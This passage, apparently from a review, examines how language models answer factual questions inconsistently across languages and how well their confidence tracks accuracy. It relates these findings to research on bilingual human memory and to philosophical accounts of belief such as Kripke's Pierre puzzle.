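| Fine-tuning | 48.4 | 56.7 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 25.9 | 13.0 |
| DCO | 45.6 | 63.2 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 30.9 | 17.3 |
| CM-Align | 47.0 | 58.9 | 4.3 | 1.6 | 36.4 | 22.2 |
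| GRPO | 46.8 | 57.2 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 33.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, original | 51.2 | 62.4 | 5.3 | 1.7 | 47.7 | 35.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 57.9 | 65.7 | 8.7 | 1.5 | 50.5 | 39.9 |
| DCO | 56.6 | 68.3 | 11.8 | 3.0 | 47.1 | 35.9 |
| CM-Align | 53.9 | 63.5 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 53.3 | 39.0 |
| GRPO | 56.0 | 64.0 | 7.7 | 1.7 | 57.1 | 44.0 |

DCO increased agreement the most but was also the only method that clearly increased shared mistakes. About a third of the unanimous answers it added in OLMo were wrong, as were about a sixth in Qwen (own calculation). With DCO, OLMo's accuracy rose from 34.1 to 39.2 percent in Swahili but fell from 75.6 to 71.9 percent in English. In Qwen, which was less dependent on English, accuracy rose in both languages.

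Fine-tuning and GRPO, which reward right answers, added almost no shared mistakes on PolyFact. But GRPO barely changed OLMo's agreement, although von Rad and colleagues describe it as driven by consistency. They report that OLMo's RankC rose by 3.3 points on a harder test of academic knowledge, but the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every language rose by 1.5 points, and the share with the right answer in every language by only 0.2 points.

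### Which gains reach new facts and languages

The PolyFact test questions cover facts absent from the training set, so the models can't have improved just by memorizing answers. But the test questions have the same format and cover the same relations as the training questions. On BMLAMA, a different set of facts, DCO's gain in RankC shrank from 5.9 points to 0.2 in OLMo and 0.5 in Qwen. The DCO study reports gains of 12 to 17 points on BMLAMA for models trained on BMLAMA questions. Agreement therefore seems to depend heavily on training with a particular kind of question.

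Other gains in the DCO study seem to extend beyond the subject used in training. After Qwen2.5-14B was trained on 390 microeconomics questions, agreement rose by 10 to 11 points in subjects such as anatomy, and accuracy in college mathematics rose by 12 points in languages other than English. Microeconomics questions teach little college mathematics, so the model may mainly have learned to choose among lettered options more reliably in those languages.

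GRPO carried over best to new languages in Qwen, and CM-Align carried over best in OLMo. With GRPO, OLMo's accuracy rose from 14 to 27 percent in Catalan and from 24 to 36 percent in Dutch, neither of which was in the training data, but it fell slightly in Greek and Hebrew. CALM's evidence for new languages is weaker. Wang and colleagues report that Japanese accuracy rose from 42.5 to 44.0 percent as they added other languages to the training, but elsewhere they give the original model's accuracy as 49.2 percent.

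A model can get better at answering open questions without gaining better access to facts. The original OLMo often produced random numbers, the word "what" or a mixture of languages, and von Rad and colleagues attribute most of GRPO's gain to fewer such answers. In languages written in Latin script, the model often gave the right answer in English, such as "London" instead of the Spanish "Londres". GRPO caused nearly as many new errors of this kind as it corrected. The researchers suspect that the training data is responsible, because Wikidata often lists the English name of a person or company as the right answer in other languages.

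### What changes inside the model

Von Rad and colleagues looked for signs that GRPO makes languages share more of the model. They selected the 1 percent of OLMo's neurons whose activity was most concentrated in particular languages. After GRPO, the number assigned to English rose by 38 percent, while the numbers for Bengali and Swahili fell by about a third. Neurons specific to Arabic and Japanese tended to appear in later layers than before. Ordinary fine-tuning produced almost none of these changes.

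They interpret this as reduced language specialization, consistent with more sharing across languages. But the method always selects 1 percent of the neurons, so it can't measure whether specialization fell overall. An increase in English neurons could equally mean that the model relies more on English.

Their second measure also fits poorly with the results. It counts the attention heads that are among the most important for both languages in a pair. Fine-tuning raised this overlap between German and French from 25 to 90 percent, and GRPO raised overlap less. Yet fine-tuning slightly lowered OLMo's RankC, so languages can share far more attention heads without giving more consistent answers.

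## Does the model know in which languages it is unreliable?

Training may never make a model's answers agree in every language, so it matters whether the model can identify its unreliable answers. Suppose it answers in English that Rashed Al Shashai is Egyptian. The user has little reason to check this unless the model also signals that it is unsure. Confidence also affects which beliefs we can attribute to the model. If it answers "Saudi Arabia" confidently in Arabic but "Egypt" hesitantly in English, the English answer looks like a guess rather than a belief. If it is confident in both, it looks like it holds contradictory beliefs.

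### Two ways to score confidence

Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort a model's answers into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{confidence}_b-\text{accuracy}_b\rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, and $N$ is the total. Suppose a model gets 45 of 60 answers right at 90 percent confidence, and 24 of 40 right at 50 percent confidence. The gaps are 15 and 10 points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 10 = 13 percent. The model is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, which the ECE doesn't show.

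A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 40 percent of the time and gives every answer 40 percent confidence has an ECE of zero. Studies therefore also report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance.

### English and other languages

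Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, measured calibration in eight model families and over 100 languages. They used multiple-choice questions and took the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. The table shows results for five of the models on MMMLU, which covers English and 14 other languages.

| Model | ECE in English (%) | ECE in other languages (%) | AUROC in English | AUROC in other languages |
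|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 | 23.1 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 20.7 | 26.8 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.8 | 21.2 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.1 | 13.7 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 28.7 | 27.2 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

All eight models separated right answers from wrong ones better in English. Llama tended to be underconfident outside English, while Aya was overconfident in every language. On a reading test in 122 language varieties, Llama's confidence was generally more informative in languages with more text on the web.

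Llama's 23.1 percent may partly reflect the format of its answers. If the four options shared all the probability, the most probable one would have at least 25 percent. But Llama's average confidence was 23.2 percent in Chinese and 24.0 percent in Japanese, so some of the probability went to other tokens. Mistral got 0.1 percent of the Bengali questions right, far below the 25 percent expected from guessing, probably because it rarely chose an option letter.

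In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) divided all the probability among the options. Their fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of only about 7 percent on a similar test in 42 languages. The gap between English and other languages still seems real, because Zhou and colleagues also found it with two other scoring methods and on open questions, where Llama's ECE averaged 17.6 percent in English and 35.4 percent in other languages.

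Some overconfidence comes from fine-tuning. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to follow instructions, its accuracy in the 42 languages rose from 32.6 to 37.2 percent, but its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 5.1 to 31.7 percent. In Yoruba, which the fine-tuning examples did not include, fine-tuning raised confidence without raising accuracy. They largely prevented the problem with label smoothing, which trains the model to give the correct token slightly less than full probability and to spread the rest evenly. With it, Gemma's ECE was 4.4 percent and its accuracy 37.0 percent.

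### Better signals before the last layer

Zhou and colleagues also measured how much probability each earlier layer gave to the model's final answer. Calibration improved through the last layer in English, but in most other languages it was best somewhat earlier, from about layer 24 of 32 in Llama, and then got worse. They suggest that English-centered training adapts the last layer to English at the expense of other languages.

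For each language, LACE uses separate test questions to find the layers that are better calibrated than the last one, then averages those layers' probabilities. It reduced Llama's average expected calibration error from 22.4 to 6.0 percent and Aya's from 24.4 to 11.4 percent. A further correction for each language brought both close to 3 percent.

The AUROC is a better test of this method, because using a model's average accuracy in each language as its confidence would also give a very low ECE. LACE raised Llama's AUROC from 0.64 to 0.73 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama's from 0.65 to 0.79, but Aya's stayed at 0.68. The Llama models' earlier layers thus contain information about which answers are right, and part of it is lost in the output, but there is no similar evidence for Aya.

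### Asking the model to check its answer

Another measure of confidence is the probability that the model answers "True" rather than "False" when asked whether its own answer is right. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) separately varied the language of the question, the answer and the request to check it. They collected about a million answers from ten open-weight models in six languages, and had each model check each of its answers in all six.

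Changing the language of the check changed the average ECE by up to 4 points, though it can't affect accuracy because the answer stays the same. Calibration error was lowest for French checks and highest for Korean or Chinese ones. One correct French answer got a confidence of 1.00 when the check was in English or French, but less than 0.001 when it was in Chinese or Hindi. Such a number is hard to treat as the model's degree of belief in the answer. However, as in Ahmad and colleagues' test, the words "True" and "False" were always in English, which may have affected the results.

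Models separated right from wrong answers slightly better on two of the three tests when they were told to answer in the language of the question or the check. The AUROC rose by 0.02 to 0.03, but calibration did not improve. On questions about a particular country's culture, history or geography, accuracy was 60.8 percent when both question and answer were in the local language and 48.5 percent when neither was. The models separated right from wrong answers almost equally well in both cases (AUROC 0.797 and 0.788).

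Human reviewers in Yeom and colleagues' study also found major defects in up to 10 of 24 Chinese and Hindi questions sampled from MMMLU, mostly mistranslated or corrupted answer options. Zhou and colleagues also used MMMLU, so faulty questions may explain some of the poor calibration they found outside English.

### Confidence in words

Users rarely see a model's probabilities, but they can ask it how sure it is. *MlingConf* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this in five languages. GPT-3.5's stated confidence had an average ECE of 19.0 percent in English and 36.7 percent in Thai, but an AUROC of 0.71 in both. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well in the two languages, but was further from its accuracy in Thai. On questions tied to one country, both accuracy and confidence estimates were best in that country's language.

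Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, found that stated confidence was the worst calibrated of the confidence estimation methods they compared. Qwen3 8B answered 18 percent of one set of open questions correctly in Spanish and 12 percent in Japanese, with expected calibration errors of 59 and 72 percent. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its stated confidence averaged about 77 percent in Spanish and 84 percent in Japanese (own calculation), so it expressed more confidence in the language where it was less accurate. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) likewise reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence over 90 percent of the time, whether or not they were right.

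*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) tested newer models on English trivia questions, the same questions in Marathi, and 201 questions that native speakers wrote from Marathi news reports, such as which city a party leader was touring in 2023. The table shows the ECE, in percent, of the confidence each model stated after answering.

| Model | English trivia | Same questions in Marathi | Local Marathi questions |
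|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 28.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.7 | 12.2 | 25.5 |

Translating the questions made little difference to calibration for GPT-5.4 and somewhat more for Claude, but both models were much worse calibrated on local facts. This may be because the local questions are harder, and Kale acknowledges that they differ from the trivia in several ways. Still, the result suggests that good calibration on translated questions doesn't guarantee good calibration on facts that appear mainly in a smaller language.

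### Does the internal signal carry over?

A model's internal vectors may show more reliably than its words whether its answer is right. Kyriakou and colleagues trained a probe to predict from these vectors whether a model's French answers were right, then applied it to other languages. The table shows this probe's AUROC for Qwen3 8B on open questions, alongside that of probes trained directly in each language (own calculation from the reported differences).

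| Language | Probe trained in French | Probe trained in the same language |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Russian | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Polish | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| English | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Japanese | 0.64 | 0.87 |

The signal carried over almost fully to Spanish and Russian, and the middle layers contributed most. The French probe missed much of the Japanese signal, although a Japanese probe detected it well. As with probes of true and false claims, the probes may succeed partly by learning which kinds of question are easy.

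In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) trained similar detectors on four models. On questions about capitals, the models' average accuracy fell from 77 percent in English to about 32 percent in Hindi and 26 percent in Urdu. The AUROC of detectors trained in each language fell only from 0.79 in English to about 0.70 in Hindi and Urdu. Datta and colleagues compare these drops as percentages, which favors the detectors because chance is an AUROC of 0.5, not zero. Measured above chance, the AUROC in Hindi was about a quarter lower than in English, still a much smaller drop than the 58 percent fall in accuracy (own calculation).

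But detectors trained only in English scored close to chance in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, at about 0.52 to 0.56. Training on all the languages together raised the scores to about 0.7. These detectors used the last layer, where representations tend to be more language-specific. This may explain why they transferred less well than Kyriakou and colleagues' probe. *MultiHaluDet* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) reports successful transfer to French, Bengali and Amharic with a detector that uses all the layers.

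### Does doubt rise where errors rise?

If models favor the same answer in every language but with less confidence in some, they should give their answers lower probabilities in the languages where they make more errors. Llama fits this prediction. Its average confidence on MMMLU fell from 58.8 percent in English to 34.5 percent in other languages, and its accuracy fell from 61.2 to 41.2 percent. Datta and colleagues also found that a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model spread its probability over far more tokens in Urdu than in English. Some of that spread may reflect uncertainty about how to spell the answer rather than which answer is right, because the model splits Urdu words into more tokens.

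Llama's confidence is a poor guide to whether an individual answer is correct, though. It was 23.8 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones in English, but only 6.3 points higher in other languages. Aya fits the prediction less well, because its confidence was distributed similarly in English and other languages even though it was less accurate outside English.

Stated confidence matches accuracy worst, since it often stays high when accuracy falls. The model's internal vectors often contain a usable signal that an answer may be wrong, so in this sense its stated confidence misrepresents its internal state. As with scattered answers, though, this uncertainty may come from a failure to retrieve a stored fact.

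### Declining to answer

A model that could identify its weak languages would decline to answer more often in them. There is little direct evidence on whether models do this, and the clearest count is old. Krause, Tufa and colleagues (2023), in *Confidently Wrong*, had native speakers label GPT-3.5's answers to 1,000 trivia questions in six languages. About 83 percent of the answers were correct in English and 13 percent in Hindi, but 99 percent of the English answers and 100 percent of the Hindi answers sounded confident, and the model never responded in any language that it didn't know.

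Later work tries to improve the decision to decline. In 2024, Feng and colleagues proposed having a model write feedback on its own answer in several related languages before deciding whether to keep it. Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *CausalAbstain*, added a check on whether the feedback is worth using, since it may also be wrong. The model judges its answer three times without feedback and three times with feedback in each language. If $D$ is the distribution of judgments without feedback, $D_i$ the distribution with feedback in language *i*, and $D_0$ a coin flip, the method uses the feedback when, for at least one language,

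$$\text{JSD}(D_i, D) > \text{JSD}(D, D_0)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is the square of the distance used in the steering study. The feedback counts only if it changes the judgments by more than they originally differed from a coin flip. A majority vote across all the languages then decides the outcome.

With this method, GPT-4o kept a right answer or withheld a wrong one on 73.8 percent of academic questions in eight languages, compared with 72.5 percent for Feng and colleagues' method. Scores ranged from 83.0 percent in Italian to 66.0 percent in Telugu.

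Always answering might work better than sometimes declining in languages where the model is strong. A rule based on GPT-4o's stated confidence made the right choice between answering and declining on only 20.8 percent of Chinese questions. If the rule declined every question, those 20.8 percent were the ones GPT-4o got wrong, and always answering would have scored 79.2 percent, above CausalAbstain's 76.5 percent. By the same reasoning, always answering would have scored only 58.7 percent in Telugu (own calculation), so declining seems to help most where the model is weak.

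A small model can pass questions it is unsure about to a larger one instead of declining to answer. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (Hossen, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in English, Bengali, Hindi and Urdu with small models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Low confidence helped identify errors the larger model would correct in reading and topic-classification tests, but it was no better than chance on knowledge and reasoning questions, where the small models were often confidently wrong. When all four languages used the same confidence threshold, the share of questions passed on differed by up to 30 percentage points between languages. Passing on the same share in each language instead lowered overall accuracy only slightly.

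## How human bilinguals remember facts across languages

Human bilinguals also find some things easier to recall in one language than in the other. In *Language-Dependent Memory in Bilingualism*, Fernandez-Duque, Standley and colleagues (2025) give examples from their own lives. One of them, who grew up speaking Romanian, easily recalls a childhood phone number in that language but struggles to give it in English.

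Bilinguals tend to recall something better in the language in which they learned it, an effect psychologists call language-dependent memory. The most established explanation is encoding specificity, the principle that people recall something better when the conditions in which they learned it return. In a 1975 experiment, scuba divers who learned lists of words underwater remembered them better underwater than on land. On this account, people store details of their surroundings along with a memory, and those details later act as cues. The language they were speaking or hearing may be one such detail.

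### Life memories

*Language-Dependent Memory* (Marian, 1999) reports two experiments with Russian–English bilingual students at Cornell University, and *Language-dependent recall of autobiographical memories* (Marian and Neisser, 2000) appears to describe the same two. The first experiment had 20 students, who were about 22 years old and had moved to the United States at an average age of 14. Each student heard 16 cue words, such as "summer" and "doctor", half in a Russian interview and half in an English one. For each word, they told the first story from their lives that came to mind, believing that the study was about storytelling. Afterwards, they said which language they had been speaking or hearing during each event. The table shows the average number of memories per interview.

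| Language at the time of the event | Russian interview | English interview |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 5.15 | 2.85 |
| English | 1.30 | 3.35 |
| Both | 1.45 | 1.75 |

In the second experiment, with 24 students, half of the cue words in each interview were in the other language. When the interview and the cue word were both in Russian, 10 of 96 cues brought up a memory from an English-speaking setting. The number rose to 17 when only the cue word was in English, 27 when only the interview was, and 37 when both were. The language of the interview had a significantly stronger effect than the language of the cue word on English memories, but not on Russian ones.

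The students told the first story they thought of, so these results show only that language affects which memory comes to mind first. The students may still have been able to recall the other memories.

Fernandez-Duque and colleagues list successful replications with several other groups, including Polish–Danish and Japanese–English bilinguals. But Marian describes a 1997 study of older Spanish–English bilinguals that found no such effect. Their memories came from an average age of 39.8 when the cues were in Spanish and 40.6 when they were in English. These people had used both languages for almost 40 years, so Marian suggests that their age at an event is a poor indicator of which language they were speaking. *Internal languages of retrieval* (2000) concludes that bilinguals do store and retrieve certain life memories in a particular language, and that this language stays the same over time.

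### Taught facts and general knowledge

In 2006, Marian and Fausey tested bilinguals' memory for facts more like those used to test language models. They taught English–Spanish bilinguals about biology, chemistry, history and mythology, then questioned them in the same language or the other one. According to Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, whose review Marian co-wrote, people gave more correct answers in the language of learning, but only if they were about equally proficient in both languages. Other studies suggest that for people with a much weaker second language, the disadvantage of being tested in it outweighs any benefit from matching the language of learning.

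The same review describes a 2007 experiment by Marian and Kaushanskaya on general knowledge. They asked 20 native Mandarin speakers who also spoke English to name, for example, a statue of someone looking into the distance with a raised arm. People were more likely to name the Statue of Liberty in English and a statue of Mao in Mandarin. On questions like this, with two correct answers, they gave the one they had learned in Mandarin 72 percent of the time when asked in Mandarin and 49 percent when asked in English, and otherwise gave the one they had learned in English. The language of the question therefore changed which correct answer people gave.

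Some questions had only one right answer, such as the capital of Illinois or of Sichuan. On these, changing the language made no significant difference to accuracy. People took 3.7 seconds to recall facts they had learned in Mandarin when asked in Mandarin and 5.6 seconds when asked in English, but this difference was significant in only some of the analyses. With 20 people and 16 such questions each, the study could easily have missed a moderate loss of accuracy.

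The study also couldn't separate language from culture, because people had learned nearly all their Mandarin answers in a Chinese setting. A question in Mandarin may simply suggest that the asker wants a Chinese example.

### Exact numbers

In *Language and number*, Spelke and Tsivkin (2001) controlled what people learned and in which language, much as researchers do when they fine-tune a model on invented facts. In one experiment, eight Russian–English bilinguals studied a made-up history lesson in one language and a made-up geography lesson in the other, going through each lesson 18 times over three sessions. They then answered two-choice questions about both lessons in both languages.

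The history lesson described farmers who met in a secret cave almost 430 years ago. People were equally fast in either language when they answered questions about objects and places, such as whether the farmers met in a cave or a house. They were faster in the language of the lesson when the questions were about exact numbers, such as whether the meeting was 430 or 480 years ago. Accuracy was high in both languages, so changing the language mainly slowed people down.

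Two further experiments, also with eight people each, gave similar results for arithmetic. After practicing exact sums in one language, people solved them faster in that language, even when it was English and they normally preferred to calculate in Russian. For estimates of sums and cube roots, the language made no difference. The language of training mattered just as much for numbers that people had practiced in both languages, so practice in reading particular number words doesn't explain the advantage for exact sums.

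Spelke and Tsivkin conclude that people store exact numbers at least partly in a language-specific form. But they consider that people may also have stored the numbers in a shared form, or translated each question back into the language of the lesson. People were also faster in the language of the lesson on questions about simple fractions, directions and times of day, which Spelke and Tsivkin had not predicted.

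Later findings on arithmetic are mixed. *Number transcoding in bilinguals* reports that a study of pupils in German–French schools replicated the drop in performance when the language changes after training. *Reevaluating the Language of Learning Advantage in Bilingual Arithmetic* describes an experiment in which bilinguals did arithmetic equally fast in their preferred and other language when each language had its own session. A difference appeared only when they switched languages within a session. Some apparent effects of language may therefore come from switching, though this wouldn't easily explain Spelke and Tsivkin's results, because each of their test sessions used a single language.

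The age at which people learn their second language may matter too. According to *Neural Basis of Simple Arithmetic Processing in a Native and Second Language*, people who learned both languages early and well typically show no robust difference in brain activity between the two languages during arithmetic, while later or less fluent learners do. Spelke and Tsivkin's participants had started learning English at about 15 or 16.

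### False memories and mixed-language speech

Mistakes can also cross from one language to another. In a standard test of false memory, people study a list such as "fountain, bridge, pool, boat", and many later believe that it included "water". Beato, Suarez and colleagues (2023), in *False memory in between-language conditions*, found only six studies with the list in one language and the test word in the other. People still made the mistake, although they had not seen the word in either language. This is probably because the list activates a meaning that both languages share.

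Most of the studies found more false memories when people had studied the list in their stronger language. In one experiment with 90 Spanish students, the false-memory rate was 48 percent after a Spanish list and 39 percent after an English one. Two other experiments found no clear difference, and three of the studies did not test the difference statistically.

People often remember the language of a word as well as its meaning. In one experiment, Beato and colleagues told students to accept only words they had studied in the language of the test. The rate of false memories was just 15 percent when the study and test languages differed. The researchers think that students rejected many of the unstudied words because they remembered studying the list in the other language.

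Mixing languages can also help people learn. In *Bilinguals have better recall for code-switched information* (Salig, Valdés Kroff and colleagues, 2026), 177 Spanish–English bilinguals listened to short stories and conversations and then retold them. They recalled 55 percent of the details from sentences that switched from English to Spanish, compared with 45 percent of the other details in the same recordings and 48 percent of those in single-language recordings. When the whole recording was in one language, people recalled these same details about as well as the others, so the details were not easier to remember in themselves.

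Salig and colleagues think that a language switch makes listeners pay more attention, perhaps because they have learned that speakers switch for emphasis. People with more experience of switching seemed to benefit more, but this analysis was not planned in advance. The study is much larger than most in this field, and the team registered its main prediction before collecting the data. The study doesn't test encoding specificity, though, because people could retell the stories in whichever language they liked.

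### Separate words and shared concepts

The best-known model of bilingual memory, Kroll and Stewart's revised hierarchical model (1994), has a separate store of words for each language and one store of concepts that both languages use. First-language words have strong links to concepts, while second-language words have weaker ones, so a beginner understands second-language words largely by translating them into the first language. Their direct links to concepts strengthen as proficiency grows.

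This model could explain why word lists in a bilingual's stronger language tend to produce more false memories, since words in that language activate concepts more strongly. But its separate word stores are hard to reconcile with evidence that both languages are active at once. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues describe experiments in which English–Spanish bilinguals who hear "clock" also look at a nail, because the Spanish word for nail, "clavo", begins like "clock". Other models, such as the bilingual interactive activation model, focus more on how words compete for recognition. According to Beato and colleagues, the main models agree that the two languages share concepts and that first-language words have stronger links to those concepts.

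The revised hierarchical model also doesn't explain language-dependent memory by itself. If first-language words simply had stronger links to concepts, people should do better in their first language no matter which language they learned a fact in. Yet Spelke and Tsivkin's participants solved sums faster in English, their second language, if they had practiced them in that language. To explain this, the memory of a fact would also have to include something about the language the person learned it in, as encoding specificity suggests.

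*Language-switching and retrieval-based learning* (Wußing, Grabner and colleagues, 2023) calls encoding specificity the assumed mechanism behind people's worse performance after a change of language, and describes an experiment with 117 people designed to test it. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues discuss several other mechanisms, including differences in grammar that direct attention to different details, and expect them to work together.

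### Comparison with language models

Like human bilinguals, language models often do better in the language in which they learned a fact. The language of a question also affects which of several acceptable answers both give. The Mandarin speakers named different statues depending on the language, much as the models named Popov more often in Russian. There is evidence that both have concepts shared across languages, which in models appear mainly in the middle layers.

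Changing the language seems to reduce accuracy much more in models than in people, but the comparison favors the people. Spelke and Tsivkin's participants rarely made mistakes in either language, whereas recent models still miss many of ECLeKTic's questions when the language changes. The participants, however, had studied each lesson 18 times and only had to choose between two answers. They could also take longer when the language changed, which a model can do only if it reasons before answering.

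Proficiency also seems to affect people and models differently. In Marian and Fausey's study, only people with similar proficiency in both languages benefited from being tested in the language they had learned the material in. Models tend to lose the most accuracy when the question is in a language they handle poorly. However, tests such as ECLeKTic don't separate the effect of changing language from the effect of using a weaker one. A closer comparison would be to teach a model new facts in each of two languages and test all of them in both, as Spelke and Tsivkin did with people.

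People can also notice when the language of a question has led them to the wrong answer. Marian describes a woman who had lived in the United States for over a decade. When asked in her native language for her apartment number, she gave the number of her old home abroad. She quickly corrected herself and explained that the way the question was asked had brought the old number to mind. She could compare the two answers because she remembered both homes and knew which one she lived in now, though this anecdote doesn't show how often bilinguals catch such errors. A model that answers in Arabic in one conversation and in English in another normally has no record of the first answer when it gives the second. Its answers can become more consistent if someone prompts it to consider several languages.

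Similar behavior can also have different causes in people and models. Spelke and Tsivkin checked beforehand that their participants could name the key items in both languages, so unfamiliar words are unlikely to explain the slower answers. Models often fail partly because they don't recognize a name in another script. The participants were slower to recall exact numbers when the language changed, but in one of Blum and colleagues' tiny models, years transferred better than cities. This is probably because the people read numbers as Russian or English words, while a model can receive the same digits in both languages.

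Encoding specificity is an account of how people store an experience together with its surroundings. A language model could also recall facts better in the language it learned them in, but without storing any such experience, because the language of a text helps predict what comes next. We therefore can't infer from the human studies whether a model has one store of facts or several, especially since researchers still disagree about how to explain the pattern in people.

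## What divergent answers mean for saying what the model believes

A person who speaks two languages can contradict themselves without reasoning badly. In *A Puzzle about Belief* (1979), the philosopher Saul Kripke imagines Pierre, a Frenchman who speaks no English and says "Londres est jolie" (London is pretty) because of what he has heard about the city. Pierre later moves to a run-down part of London and learns English from his neighbors, without translating. He then says in English that London is not pretty, but still says in French that Londres is, because he thinks London and Londres are different cities. Kripke asks whether Pierre believes that London is pretty.

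Suppose a language model answers in Arabic that Rashed Al Shashai is from Saudi Arabia, and in English that he is from Egypt. Does it believe that he is from Saudi Arabia?

### Why Pierre is a puzzle

Kripke's puzzle depends on two principles that people apply all the time. The principle of disquotation holds that a normal speaker who, on reflection, sincerely agrees with a sentence believes what it expresses. The principle of translation holds that a correct translation of a true sentence is also true. Together they imply that Pierre believes London is pretty, given what he says in French, and that he believes it is not pretty, given what he says in English.

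Each of the four possible answers about what Pierre believes has a problem. If he no longer has the French belief, he must have changed his mind, but he has taken nothing back. If he lacks the English belief, an electric shock that erased his French past would give it to him, since he would then be just like his neighbors, who have it. If he has neither belief, both problems arise. If he has both, he contradicts himself, yet even a brilliant logician in his position could not discover the contradiction by logic, because he doesn't know that the two names refer to one city.

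A stronger version adds that someone who doesn't agree with a sentence doesn't believe it. If Pierre merely has no opinion in English, we then contradict ourselves, because we have to say that he both believes and does not believe that London is pretty.

Kripke offers no solution to the puzzle, but he argues that it doesn't depend on Pierre associating different descriptions with the two names. Pierre could think of both Londres and London as the largest city in England and still take them for two cities, if he supposed that "Angleterre" and "England" named different countries. Refusing to translate the names would avoid the contradiction, but English speakers could then never report what the French believe about London.

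Salmón (2023), in *À Propos de Pierre, Does He . . . or Doesn’t He?*, answers that Pierre believes both things. On this account, a person *x* can take the same proposition *p* in different ways, called guises, and believes it if they accept it under at least one guise *g*:

$$\exists g\,[\,x \text{ grasps } p \text{ by means of } g \;\wedge\; \mathrm{BEL}(x,p,g)\,]$$

Pierre accepts the proposition under one guise and rejects it under another, so he is not irrational. The account also covers the stronger version, because someone can suspend judgment on a proposition under one guise and believe it under another. But it implies that Pierre is wrong when he sincerely says in English that he doesn't believe London is pretty.

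Lewis (1981), in *What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, instead denies that the words after "believes that" always give the content of a belief. He describes a possible world in which the beautiful city Pierre heard about was Bristol, renamed after a Sir Ogdred Londer, while the real London decayed into slums. Everything Pierre believes would be true in that world, so his beliefs are consistent. Lewis does not offer another analysis of belief sentences.

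A model that fails to connect the Arabic and Latin spellings of Al Shashai's name is in much the same position as Pierre, since it may treat them as the names of two different people. But a model that gives Ottawa as Canada's capital in English and Toronto in Chinese can presumably translate "Canada". It would then have the information that Pierre lacks, so the same explanation wouldn't apply.

Many divergent answers don't meet the conditions of the disquotation principle. A single sampled answer may not be the one the model gives most often, and it may change if the model reasons first, so it is hard to count it as agreement on reflection. In a language with little training text, the model may not qualify as a normal speaker. Before we treat an answer as evidence of a belief, we should check whether the model still gives it when asked again, when asked in other words, and when it reasons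 first.

### Three ways to describe a divided believer

An example from Lewis's own life is a better comparison for the Ottawa case. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), he recalls thinking that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He knew which street and which railroad he meant, but he never used all three beliefs at once. His beliefs were divided into fragments, each consistent, and he relied on different fragments in different situations. On this view, he believed whatever was in at least one fragment, so he believed each of the three claims but not their inconsistent conjunction.

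Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, compares such a mind to an atlas from which a person chooses a map for each task. A full description has to include what is on each map and when the person uses it. It also has to limit the number of maps, because a description with a separate map for every situation could fit any behavior and would explain nothing.

If a model's answers vary as much between two English wordings as between English and Arabic, there is little reason to speak of a separate English fragment of its beliefs. A fragment should also affect related answers. If the model believes in English that Al Shashai is Egyptian, it should name Cairo when asked in English for the capital of his country. An answer of Riyadh would be stronger evidence against the belief than Cairo would be for it, because a model could reach Cairo from a guess.

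Egan argues that fragmentation can limit the damage when some of a person's beliefs come from an unreliable source, because it keeps those beliefs from affecting the rest. The same may hold for models, since training a model to agree across languages sometimes spreads the most common mistake to a language in which it was right.

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe a mind with an "access table", which lists the information the mind can use under each condition. Their example is Jack, who can't remember the name of the person in apartment 23-H but, when asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H. An access table predicts both responses, while simply saying that Jack believes this, or that he doesn't, would predict one of them wrongly. Here is an access table for the model, with invented results.

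| Condition | Information available about Al Shashai's country |
|---|---|
| Question in Arabic | Saudi Arabia |
| Question in English | None |
| Question in English, with an instruction to reason in Arabic | Saudi Arabia |

The table doesn't specify how the model stores the fact, so it would be the same whether the model had only an Arabic copy or had a shared copy that it failed to retrieve when asked in English. Elga and Rayo see this as an advantage because they want to compare minds that work very differently. We can also often describe what a model knows without first determining where it stores that knowledge. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* draws a sharper distinction between separate storage and failed retrieval, treating limits on how a thinker processes stored representations as an alternative to fragmentation.

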